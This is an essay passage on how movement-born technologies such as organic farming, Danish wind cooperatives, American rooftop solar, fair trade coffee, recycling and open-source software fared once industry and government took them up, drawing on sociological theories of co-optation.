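On 6 December 2026 the leaders of the House and Senate agriculture committees released an agreed farm bill text and urged Congress to advance it by the end of the year (Reuters, *US lawmakers agree on farm bill text*, 2026). The environmental group Friends of the Earth welcomed provisions to strengthen organic research but said that the bill fell far short of the money needed to speed up farmers' conversion (Fox, *Despite Key Victories, Farm Bill Deal Perpetuates a Broken Food System*, 2026).

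The annual budget poses a less visible threat. The White House proposed ending Hatch Act grants in its budgets for both 2026 and 2027. These grants help land-grant universities, the state universities with a duty to serve agriculture, pay for research staff and field stations. Congress kept the grants for 2026 and has proposed stable funding for 2027. An OFRF study of nearly 200 federally funded organic projects from 2002 to 2014 found that land-grant universities received 90% of the money, so cutting their basic funding would hurt organic research even if nobody meant it to.

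The case for spending more on organic research is fairly strong, but comparing its funding with retail sales overstates it. The Organic Trade Association's *When We Invest in Organic Research, Everyone Wins* argues that organic research is still underfunded because organic products make up more than 6% of American food sales, while organic research gets less than 2% of USDA's research budget. But retail sales include imports and the cost of processing, which have little to do with what American farmers need from scientists. Other comparisons are less striking. In 2019 organic farms had about 1% of American farmland and almost 3% of farm receipts. However, basing funding on current acreage would penalise any method that farmers avoid because no one has worked out how to do it well.

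Companies paid for about three quarters of American food and agricultural research in 2014, and Carlson and colleagues note that private agricultural research has largely focused on products that organic farmers do not use. Conventional farmers therefore benefit from a large body of research that comparisons of USDA budgets leave out.

### A different spray or a different farm

A farmer with an aphid problem can replace a synthetic insecticide with a permitted plant extract and otherwise carry on as before, which is called input substitution. Or the farmer can reduce the need to spray by planting hedgerows for the insects that eat aphids, changing the rotation and altering the planting date, which is called whole-farm redesign. Redesign is closer to what the early advocates had in mind, but either approach can satisfy an inspector.

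Companies that supply farms have a clear reason to prefer substitution. Trometter and a former OFRF colleague, Gordon Merrick, point out that a company cannot patent a new way to plant cover crops or hedgerows. Research on better timing or seeding rates often leads farmers to buy less. OFRF lobbies for public research and so has an interest in this argument, but it fits the market for biological pest control well. That market includes microbes, plant extracts, pheromones (scents that disrupt insects' mating) and live predatory insects. Carlson and colleagues give estimates of worldwide sales of $349 million to $480 million a year in the early 1990s and $3.3 billion in 2018, both in 2021 dollars. Sales grew roughly seven- to ninefold, and more start-ups have been entering the field. The figures do not measure research for organic farms, because conventional growers buy these products too,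 but they show that industry will invest in alternatives to synthetic pesticides that it can sell.

Food companies, by contrast, buy crops and gain from a reliable supply however the farmer produces it. Most of their research is still product development, such as recipes and packaging. But General Mills, Perdue Farms and Kraft Heinz have organic research farms. Between 2015 and 2020, Clif Bar, an energy-bar maker that Carlson and colleagues call the leading private funder of organic research, endowed work at three universities on organic crop varieties and farming practices. An endowment suits slow research because the university keeps the money if the company loses interest.

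Public funders support both approaches. The OFRF study found that federal grants went to farmers' main concerns, including soil health, nutrients, weeds and plant breeding, and produced several dozen new publicly held crop varieties. ARS scientists have studied whole farm systems, helped by five-year funding cycles that suit long experiments better than university grants do. But some public work is about substitution. The National Institute of Food and Agriculture's *Organic Agriculture Program* mentions alternatives to antibiotics for managing disease, and the bill to expand OREI would add "organic alternatives to prohibited substances" to its priorities. Sorting projects by topic doesn't show how much money each approach gets, because a disease-resistant wheat, for instance, might save a farmer from spraying or might make a new rotation possible.

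### Who took up which questions

Government took up more of the organic research agenda than industry did. It also changed the conditions of the research as Lipson wanted, by requiring OREI grant holders to use certified organic land or facilities. By 2019 nearly 90 university locations had organic certification. Hess's "epistemic modernization", the opening of public science to outsiders' concerns, describes this better than incorporation by industry does.

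Conventional farming absorbed some of the results. Trometter and Merrick note that public research established the benefits of cover crops decades before there was much of a private market for the seed. Rodale Institute's *Final Report for LNE08-268* describes a system of cover crops and reduced ploughing that its staff spent two decades developing and that works on both organic and conventional farms. A conventional farmer can adopt it and still use herbicides. For someone who cares mainly about soil, this is a success, but it does not show up in sales of organic food.

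Nobody can sell a solution to most of the problems that remain. Organic grain growers still name yields among their main concerns. This seems at odds with Rodale's result, though Carlson and colleagues say that long-term trials suggest higher organic yields are possible. Organic farmers also lack a dependable way to control weeds without either herbicides or frequent ploughing. The answers are likely to vary with soil and climate, so a Pennsylvania trial is a doubtful guide for the South, which the OFRF study found had received the least grant money.

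Research on the movement's social aims has also lagged. Congress allowed OREI to fund work on "socioeconomic conditions", but most of the long list of topics it could fund concerned production, trade and breeding. In 2026, Trometter considered it a victory that a House spending bill would require USDA to study how organic farming affects the labour market and the environment.

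## What happened to wind and solar power when large energy companies took them up?

Many people who promoted wind and solar power in the 1970s, like many early organic farmers, wanted to change how people lived. They belonged to the alternative technology movement, a loose network of engineers, students, opponents of nuclear power and back-to-the-land communities in Europe and North America. They imagined villages and city terraces with their own wind turbines, solar water heaters and vegetable gardens, where residents could repair the equipment themselves. They blamed environmental damage on an industrial system run by experts whom ordinary people couldn't challenge, and didn't expect cleaner power stations to change that system.

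Members disagreed about how to achieve their aims. In Britain, some worked with trade unionists at the engineering company Lucas Aerospace on a plan to save jobs by making wind turbines, fuel cells and heat pumps. Others thought mass production would not serve the movement's aims, and set up centres where people lived with the equipment they were testing. One of these, the Centre for Alternative Technology in Wales, still exists. Neither approach raised much money. The British government's wind research concentrated on giant turbines, which officials judged by whether they could compete with coal-fired power stations.

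The American physicist Amory Lovins turned similar hopes into a national policy. *Energy Strategy* (Lovins, 1976) compared two paths the United States might follow over the next 50 years. The first would continue existing policy, with more large power stations. The second, the "soft energy path", would use energy more efficiently and switch to renewable sources. *From Love-ins to Logos* (Glover) lists the soft path's main features: many modest sources, fairly simple equipment, and a supply matched to each task in scale and quality. Matching quality means, for example, heating bath water directly with a solar panel instead of burning coal to make electricity to heat it.

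Lovins thought the deepest difference between the paths was social and political, according to *Soft Energy Paths*, the Environment & Society Portal's summary of the book that followed the essay. The proposal annoyed many energy experts. *Soft vs hard energy paths* collects ten critical essays, including one that calls for "A Time for Realism".

Supporters of renewable energy liked it for many other reasons. *Environmentalism and technology* (Smith, 2006) mentions local autonomy, oil depletion, acid emissions, climate change, jobs and the wish to avoid nuclear power. This variety helped supporters find new allies as public concerns shifted. It also made local control easier to drop, because a wind farm cuts carbon emissions as much when a utility owns it.

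### Starting small in Denmark

Denmark had more reason than most countries to try wind power, because imported oil supplied 88% of its energy in the 1970s and many Danes opposed nuclear power. In the mid-1970s a carpenter, Christian Riisager, built a small turbine and connected it to the grid. By 1978, teachers, students and volunteers at the Tvind schools in western Denmark had built one of the largest wind turbines in the world.

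Small turbines like Riisager's proved the better starting point for an industry. Farm machinery makers already had the workshops and skills to build them. They could sell a few turbines, find out what broke and make the next model slightly larger. The government provided a test station, access to the grid and subsidies for buyers. In 1978 owners formed the Danish Wind Turbine Owners' Association. REN21's *Renewables 2016 Global Status Report* (2016) begins its account of modern community energy with this association. Owners shared figures on output and breakdowns, so buyers could see which turbines to avoid.

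In *Bricolage versus breakthrough*, Garud and Karnøe use "bricolage" for this way of making progress with whatever is at hand. In their account, nobody directed the whole effort, but different people contributed to the technology and their contributions gradually built momentum.

Garud and Karnøe contrast the Danish approach with the "breakthrough" Americans sought. After the oil embargo of the early 1970s, the US government paid large engineering companies, several of them aerospace companies, to develop very big turbines. Sovacool (2012) reports that the US spent twenty times as much as Denmark on wind power research between 1975 and 1988, through centralised and hierarchical programmes. Yet by 1990 Danish manufacturers had supplied 45% of the world's turbine capacity. In 1985 alone they sold about 2,000 turbines to California. When General Electric later became the largest American turbine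 manufacturer, it bought a patent from the German company Tacke instead of using an American design.

Denmark had its own programme for large turbines, but Karnøe (2012), in *How disruptive is wind power?*, judges that it did poorly in the 1980s compared with the small ones. Danish amateurs therefore seem to have done better than American engineers more because they started small than because they were Danish.

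The amateurs' advantage didn't last. *(Wind) Power to the People* (Hudson, 2017) summarises a reply to Garud and Karnøe by Hendry and Harborne, who accept that tinkerers mattered early on but argue that the industry later needed science and a lot of money. In 2017 a project in Thyborøn, Denmark, connected four 7-megawatt turbines to the grid, each more powerful than anything the American programme had built. The American engineers were right that wind power would come to use very large machines, but they tried to build them before anyone had learned enough from smaller ones.

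### Who owned the turbines

Professional manufacturers took over making turbines while ordinary Danes still owned most of them. At first, Danish law kept ownership local. Owners had to live within a set distance of their turbine, and from 1985 the law also limited how many shares each person could buy in a jointly owned one, based on their household's electricity use. *The past, present and uncertain future of community energy in Denmark* (Gorroño-Albizu, Sperling and Djørup, 2019) explains that a few neighbours who wanted a turbine couldn't buy all the shares themselves, so they called a public meeting and invited everyone nearby to join, often before choosing a site or working out the costs.

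The utilities did not fear wind turbines, according to Karnøe, but they showed little interest in owning any. In 1985 the government told them to build 100 megawatts of wind power, and they made their first investments in 1987. More orders followed in the 1990s. This differs from Hess's usual sequence, in which large firms move in because a market has become attractive.

The Danish government relaxed the rules on turbine ownership, and by 2000 it had removed the requirement that owners live nearby. Observers often attribute this to the rising size and price of turbines. Many farmers bought turbines in the late 1990s. Others formed "guilds", closed partnerships in which investors vote in proportion to their shares, whereas a cooperative is open to new members and gives each member one vote. Gorroño-Albizu and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 60% of the Danish wind companies owned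 by groups of citizens have five or fewer shareholders.

The Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung (2020), a German left-wing foundation, recalls that the growth of renewable energy in Europe seemed for a while inseparable from the spread of citizen ownership. In Denmark the link lasted longer than many people assume. Gorroño-Albizu and colleagues estimate that citizens owned 52% of the country's 5,246 megawatts of wind capacity at the end of 2016, or 67% excluding large offshore wind farms.

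With a few exceptions, the researchers counted any owner with ten turbines or fewer as a "citizen", so the 52% includes wealthy farmers and small investment partnerships as well as village cooperatives. Individuals owned at least 23% of the total capacity and groups about a tenth. The records don't show how the rest of the 52% divides between individuals and groups. These figures are much less encouraging for someone who wanted decisions about energy to be democratic than for someone who only wanted to keep the utilities from owning everything.

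Large energy companies took over only part of the industry. After 2000, citizens and large investors could build on land under the same rules, and citizens built more. At sea, the government auctioned the right to build through tenders, and large energy companies won all of them. Bidders have to spend money on plans before they know whether they will win. A company with many projects can absorb the loss if its bid fails, but a cooperative that wants to build one wind farm may have no other project to recover the money from.

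In 2018 Danish politicians agreed to favour large offshore wind farms, and around the same time the government introduced tenders for wind power on land too. Of the 2,747 megawatts of wind capacity that citizens owned, 1,711 were at least 15 years old in 2018. Gorroño-Albizu and colleagues calculate that in the worst case, where large investors replaced all of those older turbines, citizens' share would fall to 20% by some point between 2023 and 2028. The Ferret, a Scottish investigative news outlet, reports that Denmark still has around 633 energy communities, but this number doesn't show how much electricity they produce or how much of the wind capacity they own.

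### Germany before and after auctions

German renewable energy also came out of a fight over nuclear power. *Die soziale Dynamik der regenerativen Energien* (Rosenbaum, Mautz and Byzio, 2005), a study of the movement's social history, describes it as a direct challenge to an electricity industry in which a few companies controlled both production and distribution. Its supporters wanted small power plants in many places, with many kinds of owner. They also thought energy policy should put protecting nature first, whereas the big utilities justified themselves by supplying cheap and reliable power.

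Germany later guaranteed producers of renewable electricity a payment meant to cover their costs. This greatly reduced the risk for homeowners, farmers and citizens' groups, who could estimate their income before borrowing money. According to the study, many citizens' wind projects chose to be limited partnerships because this legal form gave them stability, but it also made it easier to move into commercial business. As in organic farming, some of the movement's own members were becoming an industry.

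According to figures that Gorroño-Albizu and colleagues cite, citizens owned 47% of Germany's decentralised renewable capacity in 2012 and 50.4% of its onshore wind capacity. They reached those shares without special incentives for citizen owners. Germany moved to auctions for onshore wind in 2017 and gave citizens' companies easier terms to protect them. Professional developers then organised many of the companies that won on those terms. Gorroño-Albizu and colleagues warn that a loose definition can let large and distant investors count as a "citizen project". Official counts of citizen ownership after 2017 could therefore be high even where local residents had little say.

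### Did environmental groups make wind power grow?

In *Social Movements and Industry Development* (2009), the sociologist Ion Bogdan Vasi tested whether the environmental movement affected the growth of the wind industry. Vasi compared countries and regions within countries, using statistics on environmental groups, wind conditions and politics. Wind power grew fastest in places with many environmental groups and either good wind or a political system open to the groups' demands. Rapid growth was less likely in places with a strong movement but neither of these advantages.

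Vasi added case studies to explain the pattern, and expanded them into a book with more than 70 interviews, *Winds of Change* (Vasi, 2011). He identifies several ways environmentalists helped. They campaigned for renewable energy policies and then for governments to carry them out. They persuaded consumers to ask for clean power, including on American college campuses. They also changed what people in the energy industry considered a sensible power source, in some cases by starting companies themselves.

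Sine and Lee (2009), in *Tilting at windmills*, reached a similar conclusion about new companies in the United States. They examined the wind industry from 1978 to 1992 and found that social resources such as environmental groups had more effect on attempts to start wind businesses than the availability of windy land did.

Neither study can fully separate the movement's influence from other differences between places. Norway, for example, had plenty of hydroelectric power and its own oil, so it needed wind less than Denmark did, however hard its environmentalists campaigned. Vasi's interviews help by showing what activists did, although people who took part in a success may overstate their role. Together, the evidence suggests that engineers and investors would not have built the wind industry as quickly without the movement.

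Both studies measure industry growth, which is only one of the four goals Hess distinguishes. A movement could score very well on Vasi's measure while losing control of every turbine, so the Danish ownership figures are needed alongside it.

### American rooftop solar

Solar panels on a family's roof look much closer to the vision of the 1970s than an offshore wind farm does. In the United States they also caused a more direct conflict with utilities, largely over "net metering", which lets a household that produces more electricity than it needs during the day send the surplus to the grid for credit on its bill. The utility sells less electricity but still has to maintain the wires. Utilities argue that this shifts costs onto customers without panels, who are often poorer or rent their homes. Solar companies reply that rooftop panels save utilities money elsewhere.

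Hess reports that utilities campaigned to restrict or end net metering, and limited their own financial support for rooftop systems. Environmental and consumer groups helped the solar companies defend the policies those companies relied on. The solar companies gained much richer allies through "third-party ownership", in which a company pays for the panels and keeps them, and the household leases them or buys the electricity they produce. The household avoids a large upfront payment, and the owner of thousands of such systems has a fairly predictable income, which attracted heavy investment from finance and technology companies.

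Hess calls this "countervailing industrial power", meaning that large companies from another industry take the challengers' side. It can also come from within the industry being challenged, as when Green Mountain Power, a utility in Vermont, broke with other utilities and adopted the new forms of ownership and generation. In either case, the movement benefits because big companies don't all want the same thing.

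The alliance kept the panels small and spread across many buildings, as the movement wanted, but it did less for ownership. A household that leases its panels depends somewhat less on its utility, though it usually stays connected, and now depends on a finance company too. Investors also have little reason to stay if returns fall. In 2023, California, the largest market for rooftop solar, sharply cut the credit new solar households receive for their surplus power, and new installations dropped.

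### From love-ins to logos

Glover, who had been part of the environmental movement, argued in 2006 that renewable energy had ended as a social movement. At the time, BP was presenting itself as "Beyond Petroleum", and large energy companies were buying up renewable businesses. Glover objected to the companies' aims as well as their ownership. By the 1980s, small wind turbines, solar heaters and biogas digesters had solved the limited problem of supplying a household or village that was willing to live modestly. The companies were trying to supply a society that used a great deal of energy and didn't want to notice any change.

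In Glover's view, this created new difficulties at every step. People who use little power can wait for the wind to do some jobs, but a society that expects unlimited electricity at any hour needs backup. Bigger turbines produce cheaper power but spoil more views. Sending electricity over long distances wastes some of it. Each change that helped renewable energy fit the existing system therefore took away one of its original advantages. Glover doubted that renewable energy could ever meet demand on this scale, and predicted that lower prices would not bring widespread adoption.

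The technical part of this argument has not held up well. When Glover was writing, almost no rich country got more than a few percent of its energy from the newer renewable sources. According to REN21, an international renewable energy network, renewables (including biomass) rose from 16% of Denmark's electricity consumption in 2000 to 82% in 2023, and from 5% to 45% of its total energy use. Coal imports and carbon dioxide emissions fell significantly, while the economy grew from $263 billion to $378 billion. Wind and solar have also become far cheaper elsewhere, and people buy much more of them. But Glover was right that politics came first. Governments created secure markets, which allowed manufacturers to expand, and expansion brought prices down.

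The claim about the end of a movement is harder to judge, because Glover doesn't separate a turbine's size from whether it is connected to the grid and whether neighbours or a corporation own it. Danish cooperatives sold power to the grid from early on, and their members mostly led ordinary lives, so they had already given up on self-sufficiency when local ownership was strongest. Byrne and Toly make a related point in *Energy as a Social Project*, criticising the "euphoric" belief that green technology will bring local self-determination. Local control may therefore not have depended on small turbines, and the move to larger ones didn't necessarily end it.

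People who welcomed the big companies reasonably replied to Glover that nobody else could build enough. This is convincing for manufacturing. Turbines and solar panels reached economies of scale only in the early 2000s, when much of the production moved to China, and no network of village workshops could have matched those costs. But a cooperative can buy its turbines instead of making them.

The reply is much weaker for wind farms on land, where Danish citizens built more than large investors did under equal rules. The best-known offshore test is Middelgrunden, a 20-turbine wind farm near Copenhagen that opened in 2000. The International Energy Agency's *Denmark community ownership of renewables* (2023) reports that 8,650 Danes raised €23 million to buy half of it, and the city's utility owned the other half. In the newer project at Thyborøn, about 1,400 local residents own 55% of the four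 turbines, and a customer-owned utility bought the rest.

These projects are fairly small, though they show that ordinary people can pay for offshore wind turbines. The cooperative's half of Middelgrunden has a capacity of 20 megawatts, while Denmark's five large offshore wind farms average about 228. Citizens could perhaps buy shares in something that big, as they do in any listed company, but they would probably have little influence over it. Denmark also had a long tradition of cooperatives. A country without one might have had to choose between building quickly and keeping control local, and since climate change gets worse with delay, it isn't obvious that it should have chosen local control.

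### Control, demand and the neighbours

The energy companies adopted wind turbines and solar panels, along with much of the knowledge of how to build and run them. They changed the scale of projects and, especially offshore, who owned them. Their commitment varied with profits. Glover noted that even in the years of "Beyond Petroleum", the oil companies spent only a small part of their overall budgets on renewables. In 2025 BP cut its spending on renewables to concentrate on oil and gas.

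Governments have had the most power to decide what kind of renewable energy industry would develop, because they set the rules on ownership, payments and auctions. Ricardo Energy & Environment's *Cost and financing aspects of community renewable energy projects* attributes 25 years of change in Danish ownership mainly to changes in subsidies and the law. The law also affects who owns Danish district heating, in which a central plant pipes hot water to many buildings. It forbids heating companies to make a profit, so commercial investors mostly stay away, and users still own nearly all of this large, expensive technology. In 2016, 341 of the country's 407 district heating companies were consumer cooperatives and another 47 belonged to municipalities.

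Lower demand for energy was a central part of the soft path, but companies had little reason to pursue it, since most of them earn more by selling more. *Amory Lovins's Farewell to Fossil Fuels* (2012), published by RMI, the institute Lovins co-founded, reports that the United States was using half the energy it would have needed at 1975 levels of efficiency, close to what the 1976 essay had drawn for the soft path. Total energy use still rose over that period because the economy grew faster than efficiency improved, so the result counts as a success if the goal was less waste, but not if it was less consumption.

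In Britain, the government did more than industry to take up this goal. In the 1970s Durham Friends of the Earth used job-creation grants to train unemployed people to insulate the homes of pensioners and others who struggled with their heating bills. Other groups copied the idea, and it eventually became a permanent government programme. The programme combined lower demand with fair access to energy, and is one of the British movement's more lasting practical achievements, though it has attracted much less attention than wind turbines.

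Getting local consent has become a problem for the industry. Bues, who compared Brandenburg in Germany with Ontario in Canada, describes movements against wind turbines as a major obstacle to building more. From 2009 Danish developers had to offer people living nearby 20% of the shares in a new wind project at cost price. Gorroño-Albizu and colleagues report that this did little to win over opponents, who didn't want to buy shares in a project they were trying to stop. The offer also came late in the planning process, whereas the early cooperatives had often called their first public meeting before anyone had chosen a site.

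## What decides how much of its programme a movement keeps?

Organic growers lost control of their label to USDA, while Danish citizens still owned about half of their country's wind capacity in 2016. Researchers have proposed several reasons why some movements keep more of their programme than others once a large organisation takes an interest in them. Fair trade coffee, recycling and open-source software help test these explanations, because large companies became deeply involved in all three, with quite different results.

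### Why organisations let outsiders in

The oldest explanation comes from the sociologist Philip Selznick's study of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in the early 1940s. Congress had created the agency in 1933 to build dams, supply electricity and help farmers in one of the poorest parts of the United States. *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) defined "cooptation" as bringing new people into an organisation's leadership or policy-making to avert a threat to its stability or existence.

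What an organisation gives newcomers depends on the threat it faces. If it only needs to look legitimate, it can give them seats and titles and keep the decisions for itself, which Selznick called formal cooptation. But it may have to share decisions with newcomers whose real power it depends on, usually without announcing it. Selznick called this informal cooptation.

The TVA did both. It set up local farmers' associations, which had little influence. It also handed its farm programme to the land-grant colleges and their allies in the American Farm Bureau Federation, which represented mainly better-off farmers and could have caused the agency serious trouble. As a result, the TVA's agricultural staff came to oppose another federal agency that helped poor tenant farmers, and the TVA gave up its policy of keeping wide strips of land around its reservoirs in public ownership.

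In Selznick's study of the TVA, the outsiders who mattered most were the local establishment, and they changed the agency more than it changed them. So his theory predicts that outsiders who join an organisation will influence its decisions if it needs something from them, and will otherwise get only a title. People now tend to cite him for the broader idea that institutions tame their critics.

### Acceptance and results

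Later sociologists mostly use "co-optation" for the case in which challengers get the title alone. William Gamson made that meaning precise in *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), which followed 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945. Gamson asked whether a group's opponents came to accept it as a valid spokesman for legitimate interests. Separately, Gamson asked whether the people it spoke for gained new advantages during the challenge or soon afterwards. Combining the answers gives four outcomes:

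| | Many new advantages | Few or none |
|---|---|---|
| **Opponents accepted the group** | Full response: 20 groups | Co-optation: 5 groups |
| **Opponents did not accept it** | Pre-emption: 6 groups | Collapse: 22 groups |

Gamson drew the groups at random from a list of hundreds, which is rare in this field. Fuller reports that 49% won most or all of the advantages they sought, which matches the 26 groups in the table. Strikingly, 42 of the 53 groups got both acceptance and advantages or got neither. Only five were co-opted, though that is one in five of those whose opponents accepted them.

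Pre-emption gets less attention than co-optation but is at least as relevant to industry. For example, when a waste company starts collecting bottles and the volunteer recycling centre closes, the activists lose their role but get part of what they asked for.

Gamson's data do little to explain why a group reaches one of his four outcomes rather than another. *The outcomes of social movements* (Giugni, 1994) points out that Gamson hardly used the four outcomes and mostly analysed acceptance and advantages separately. Groups did better if they had a single demand, a centralised and bureaucratic organisation, and no internal splits. *The success of protest groups* (Steedly and Foley, 1979) reanalysed the data with better statistics and found that groups with many strong allies tended to succeed, while groups that threatened to replace or destroy established ones usually failed. This fits Hess's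 observation that movements find it easier to add a technology than to end one.

Jack Goldstone reanalysed the same data in 1980 and found that a group's organisation and tactics had no effect on its success, and that national crises better explained when groups succeeded. The dispute between Goldstone and Gamson was never fully resolved. Fifty-three cases are too few to settle it, many of the groups were trade unions, and one group's success may have helped another's. The groups also mostly challenged employers and governments, and none was trying to sell an alternative technology to a modern industry.

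### Fitting in or changing the rules

A new technology usually needs some shelter from ordinary competition at first, such as a subsidy or a group of buyers who will put up with its faults. In *What is protective space?* (2012), Adrian Smith and Rob Raven distinguish two ways that supporters of an alternative technology can prepare it to leave that shelter. Supporters can make it competitive under the industry's existing rules ("fit and conform"), or they can change the rules so that its virtues count ("stretch and transform").

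In the coffee trade, for example, a fair trade brand that competes on taste and price in supermarkets conforms to the existing rules, while an international agreement that supports the price of all coffee changes them. Such an agreement existed until its export quotas collapsed in 1989. A brand that conforms needs only a shop willing to stock it. Changing the rules requires governments, and a government may later change them back, as Denmark's did with its rules on who could own a turbine.

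The distinction describes choices better than it predicts results. Many innovations do some of each, and a conforming product can build up the customers and companies that later lobby for new rules. Danish turbines fitted into the ordinary grid from the start, while Danish law kept ownership local.

Bonno Pel argues in *Trojan horses in transitions* (2016) that an industry also changes when it absorbs an innovation. It hires people who believe in the innovation, learns new methods and makes promises it may later have to keep, so the industry and the innovation capture each other. Selznick's study of the TVA supports this, with the roles reversed. The weakness of the argument is that people can use it to excuse almost anything. If an industry has not changed after ten years, an optimist can always say that the change is still coming. To test the argument, someone has to say beforehand what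 change in the industry would count as evidence, and by when it should happen.

### Fair trade coffee

Fair trade began with charities and small shops that wanted to pay poor producers more than the market did. For coffee, the rules came to include a guaranteed minimum price, an extra payment for community projects, part-payment before the harvest, and democratic farmers' cooperatives. In 1997, national labelling bodies formed an international certifier, now called Fairtrade International, whose American member was TransFair USA.

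Jaffee and Howard (2016) report in *Who's the Fairest of Them All?* that an American company at first had to buy at least 5% of its coffee on fair trade terms to use the label. In 2000 the campaign group Global Exchange planned protests outside Starbucks shops in about 30 cities. A few days before the protests, Starbucks agreed to sell certified coffee. It started with less than 1% of its purchases, and TransFair, the certifier, dropped the 5% threshold.

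This is roughly what Selznick's theory would predict. The campaigners could embarrass Starbucks but could not interrupt its supply of beans, and they won a small, visible concession. In 2004 Starbucks also introduced its own sourcing standard, C.A.F.E. Practices, which it developed with the environmental group Conservation International. The standard does not guarantee farmers a minimum price.

Other large companies followed, and worldwide sales of fair trade goods rose from less than $1 billion in 2001 to more than $7 billion about a decade later. The standards loosened during the same years. A chocolate bar could carry a version of the label with as little as 20% fair trade content, and a survey found that most consumers saw no difference between that version and the full one. Certifiers admitted banana plantations belonging to Dole and Chiquita without requiring trade unions. *Where now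 for fair trade* (Doherty and Davies, 2012) reports that in December 2008 the international body suspended its requirements for traceability and advance payment in several commodities.

Doherty and Davies, who had worked in fair trade for years, warn against blaming all of this on the big companies. They went through the founding principles one at a time and found that nobody had ever really enforced three of them. Inflation had also been eroding the minimum price for coffee for more than a decade before Starbucks arrived, because nobody had linked the price to the cost of living. Even then, the minimum was often well above the market price. It was $1.26 a pound in 1988, and Jaffee and Howard calculate that it would have had to reach $2.70 by 2014 to buy farmers as much. Fairtrade International raised it to $1.80 in 2023.

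Doherty and Davies find one way that loose enforcement directly hurt the pioneers. Small fair trade companies had paid to build supply chains that they could trace back to each cooperative. Large companies that entered later did not have to make this investment, so they could undercut the pioneers while using the same label.

By 2011 nearly all the small and medium-sized American companies that had joined TransFair out of conviction, such as the worker-owned Equal Exchange, had left. That year TransFair renamed itself Fair Trade USA and announced it was leaving the international system, mainly to certify coffee plantations. Its chief executive, Paul Rice, argued with some force that fair trade was excluding hired farmworkers, "the poorest of the poor", since a landless coffee picker can't join a landowners' cooperative. The cooperatives objected, also with good reason, that plantations would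 compete with them for a limited number of buyers. Fair trade producer organisations sold only 31% of their harvests on fair trade terms in 2011.

Different people ran the two bodies. Jaffee and Howard report that the American certifier had almost no meaningful participation by civil society groups and that its chief executive held considerable power. Fairtrade International, which kept coffee closed to plantations, at first gave small producers no vote. They pushed for one for more than ten years, and by 2014 they held half the seats in its general assembly and four of the 11 on its board.

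American shoppers soon had four fair trade labels to choose from. Researchers generally expect newer labels to be laxer than the original, because industries create them to avoid strict standards. But some of the new American labels were stricter, including the Small Producers' Symbol, which Latin American and Caribbean farmers' organisations set up. Labels could set stricter standards because no federal law reserves the words "fair trade", whereas an organic certifier may not demand more than USDA does. The lack of such a law also allowed Fair Trade USA to break away and keep using the words. Jaffee and Howard expect the strictest labels to struggle, because they have less money and shoppers can't easily see how they differ.

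### Recycling

American recycling began further from business than fair trade did. Around the first Earth Day in 1970, volunteers opened drop-off centres for bottles, cans and newspapers. *Social movements, field frames and industry emergence* (Lounsbury, Ventresca and Hirsch, 2003) describes activists who hoped that recycling would strengthen local communities and make people question a wasteful economy. Waste companies and federal officials preferred plants that burned rubbish to make electricity, and for most of the 1970s these plants looked like the modern solution.

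The incinerators proved expensive, and residents who worried about ash and toxic fumes fought to keep them out. Cities short of landfill needed an alternative, and recycling was available. By then its advocates had a national coalition that worked with industry. They increasingly presented recycling as a practical part of waste management and said less about consumption. Cities began to pay for kerbside collection, and large waste companies such as Waste Management and Browning-Ferris took over much of the business.

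David Pellow's *Garbage Wars* (2002) describes how the design changed in Chicago, where the city passed over the Resource Center, a local non-profit that collected recyclables separately. In 1995 the city started a scheme in which residents put recyclables into blue bags that went into the same trucks as the rubbish, and Waste Management ran the plants that sorted them afterwards. This saved the city from buying a second fleet of trucks, but bags burst, paper got dirty, and workers had to pick through garbage to find what was worth selling. Chicago ended the scheme in 2008.

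Americans recycled or composted less than 10% of municipal waste in 1980 and 35% in 2017, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency. Over the same period, the waste each person produced rose from about 3.7 pounds a day to 4.5. Waste companies earn nothing from rubbish that people never create, so it's not surprising that the industry didn't take up the movement's goal of reducing waste.

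Activists proposed a refundable deposit on every bottle and can, which would make the drinks industry deal with its own packaging. Oregon passed such a law in 1971. Drinks and packaging companies fought similar bills across the country, and only ten states have such a law today. Kerbside collection suited these companies much better because cities paid for it.

### Open-source software

In 1983 the programmer Richard Stallman announced a plan to write an operating system that anyone could use, study, change and share. He considered closed software unjust because its users can't see or control what their computers are doing.

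Stallman used copyright, which normally lets an author forbid copying, to protect the right to copy. Under the GNU General Public License (GPL), published in 1989, anyone may copy and alter a program, but whoever distributes an altered version must offer its source code on the same terms. Linus Torvalds soon adopted the GPL for Linux, a kernel (the core of an operating system) that now runs most of the world's servers and, inside Android, most of its phones.

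Companies do most of the work on Linux. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit funded largely by technology companies, reported in 2017 that paid developers did well over 80% of the kernel's development. Linux is still open, though the coffee and recycling cases might suggest that these companies would have closed it off by now. They would find that very hard to do. The licence lets Intel's competitors use the improvements in any kernel Intel distributes. Thousands of people and companies own the copyright in small pieces of the code, so no buyer could collect all the permissions needed to change the licence.

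Hess used open-source software as one of the original examples of large corporations redesigning a movement's technology, and companies did find ways around the GPL's purpose. The makers of the TiVo television recorder published their version of Linux, as the licence required, but built the machine so that it would not run any version a customer had altered. Web companies could run altered programs on their own servers without having to publish their changes, because the GPL applies only when someone distributes a program. In 2007 Stallman's Free Software Foundation released new licences that dealt with both problems, but the Linux developers kept the old one, and Google forbids its engineers to use software under the licence written for servers.

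The code has therefore stayed open, but most people have no more control over their phones than Stallman's generation had over closed software. How much of the openness comes from the licence is also debatable. Many successful projects use permissive licences, which let companies keep their changes secret, yet companies still contribute because sharing the maintenance is cheaper than doing it alone. But Sony built the PlayStation 4's operating system on FreeBSD, a free system with a permissive licence, and kept the result closed. If FreeBSD had been under the GPL, Sony would have had to publish its changes. The licence probably matters most when a company sees an advantage in secrecy.

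Pel's idea that capture runs both ways fits this case better than the other two. In 2001 Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, called Linux "a cancer". In 2016 Microsoft joined the Linux Foundation, and in 2018 it bought GitHub, the website where most open-source developers work. Microsoft's programmers now publish much code that the company would once have kept secret, though Windows and Office are still closed-source.

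### Getting past the incumbents

Movements also choose how to present themselves to an industry that resists them. Hess describes three strategies in *Institutional Change, Industrial Transitions, and Regime Resistance Politics*, a chapter of the 2016 book that draws on fights over American energy policy. One is to find allies in neighbouring industries, as rooftop solar companies did in finance and technology.

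Another strategy, which Hess calls "ideological judo", is to argue for a change in terms of the incumbents' own ideology. In Georgia in 2013, the Tea Party organiser Debbie Dooley campaigned with environmentalists for solar power, appealing to consumer choice and opposition to monopoly. The state's Republican regulators then ordered the local utility to buy much more solar power.

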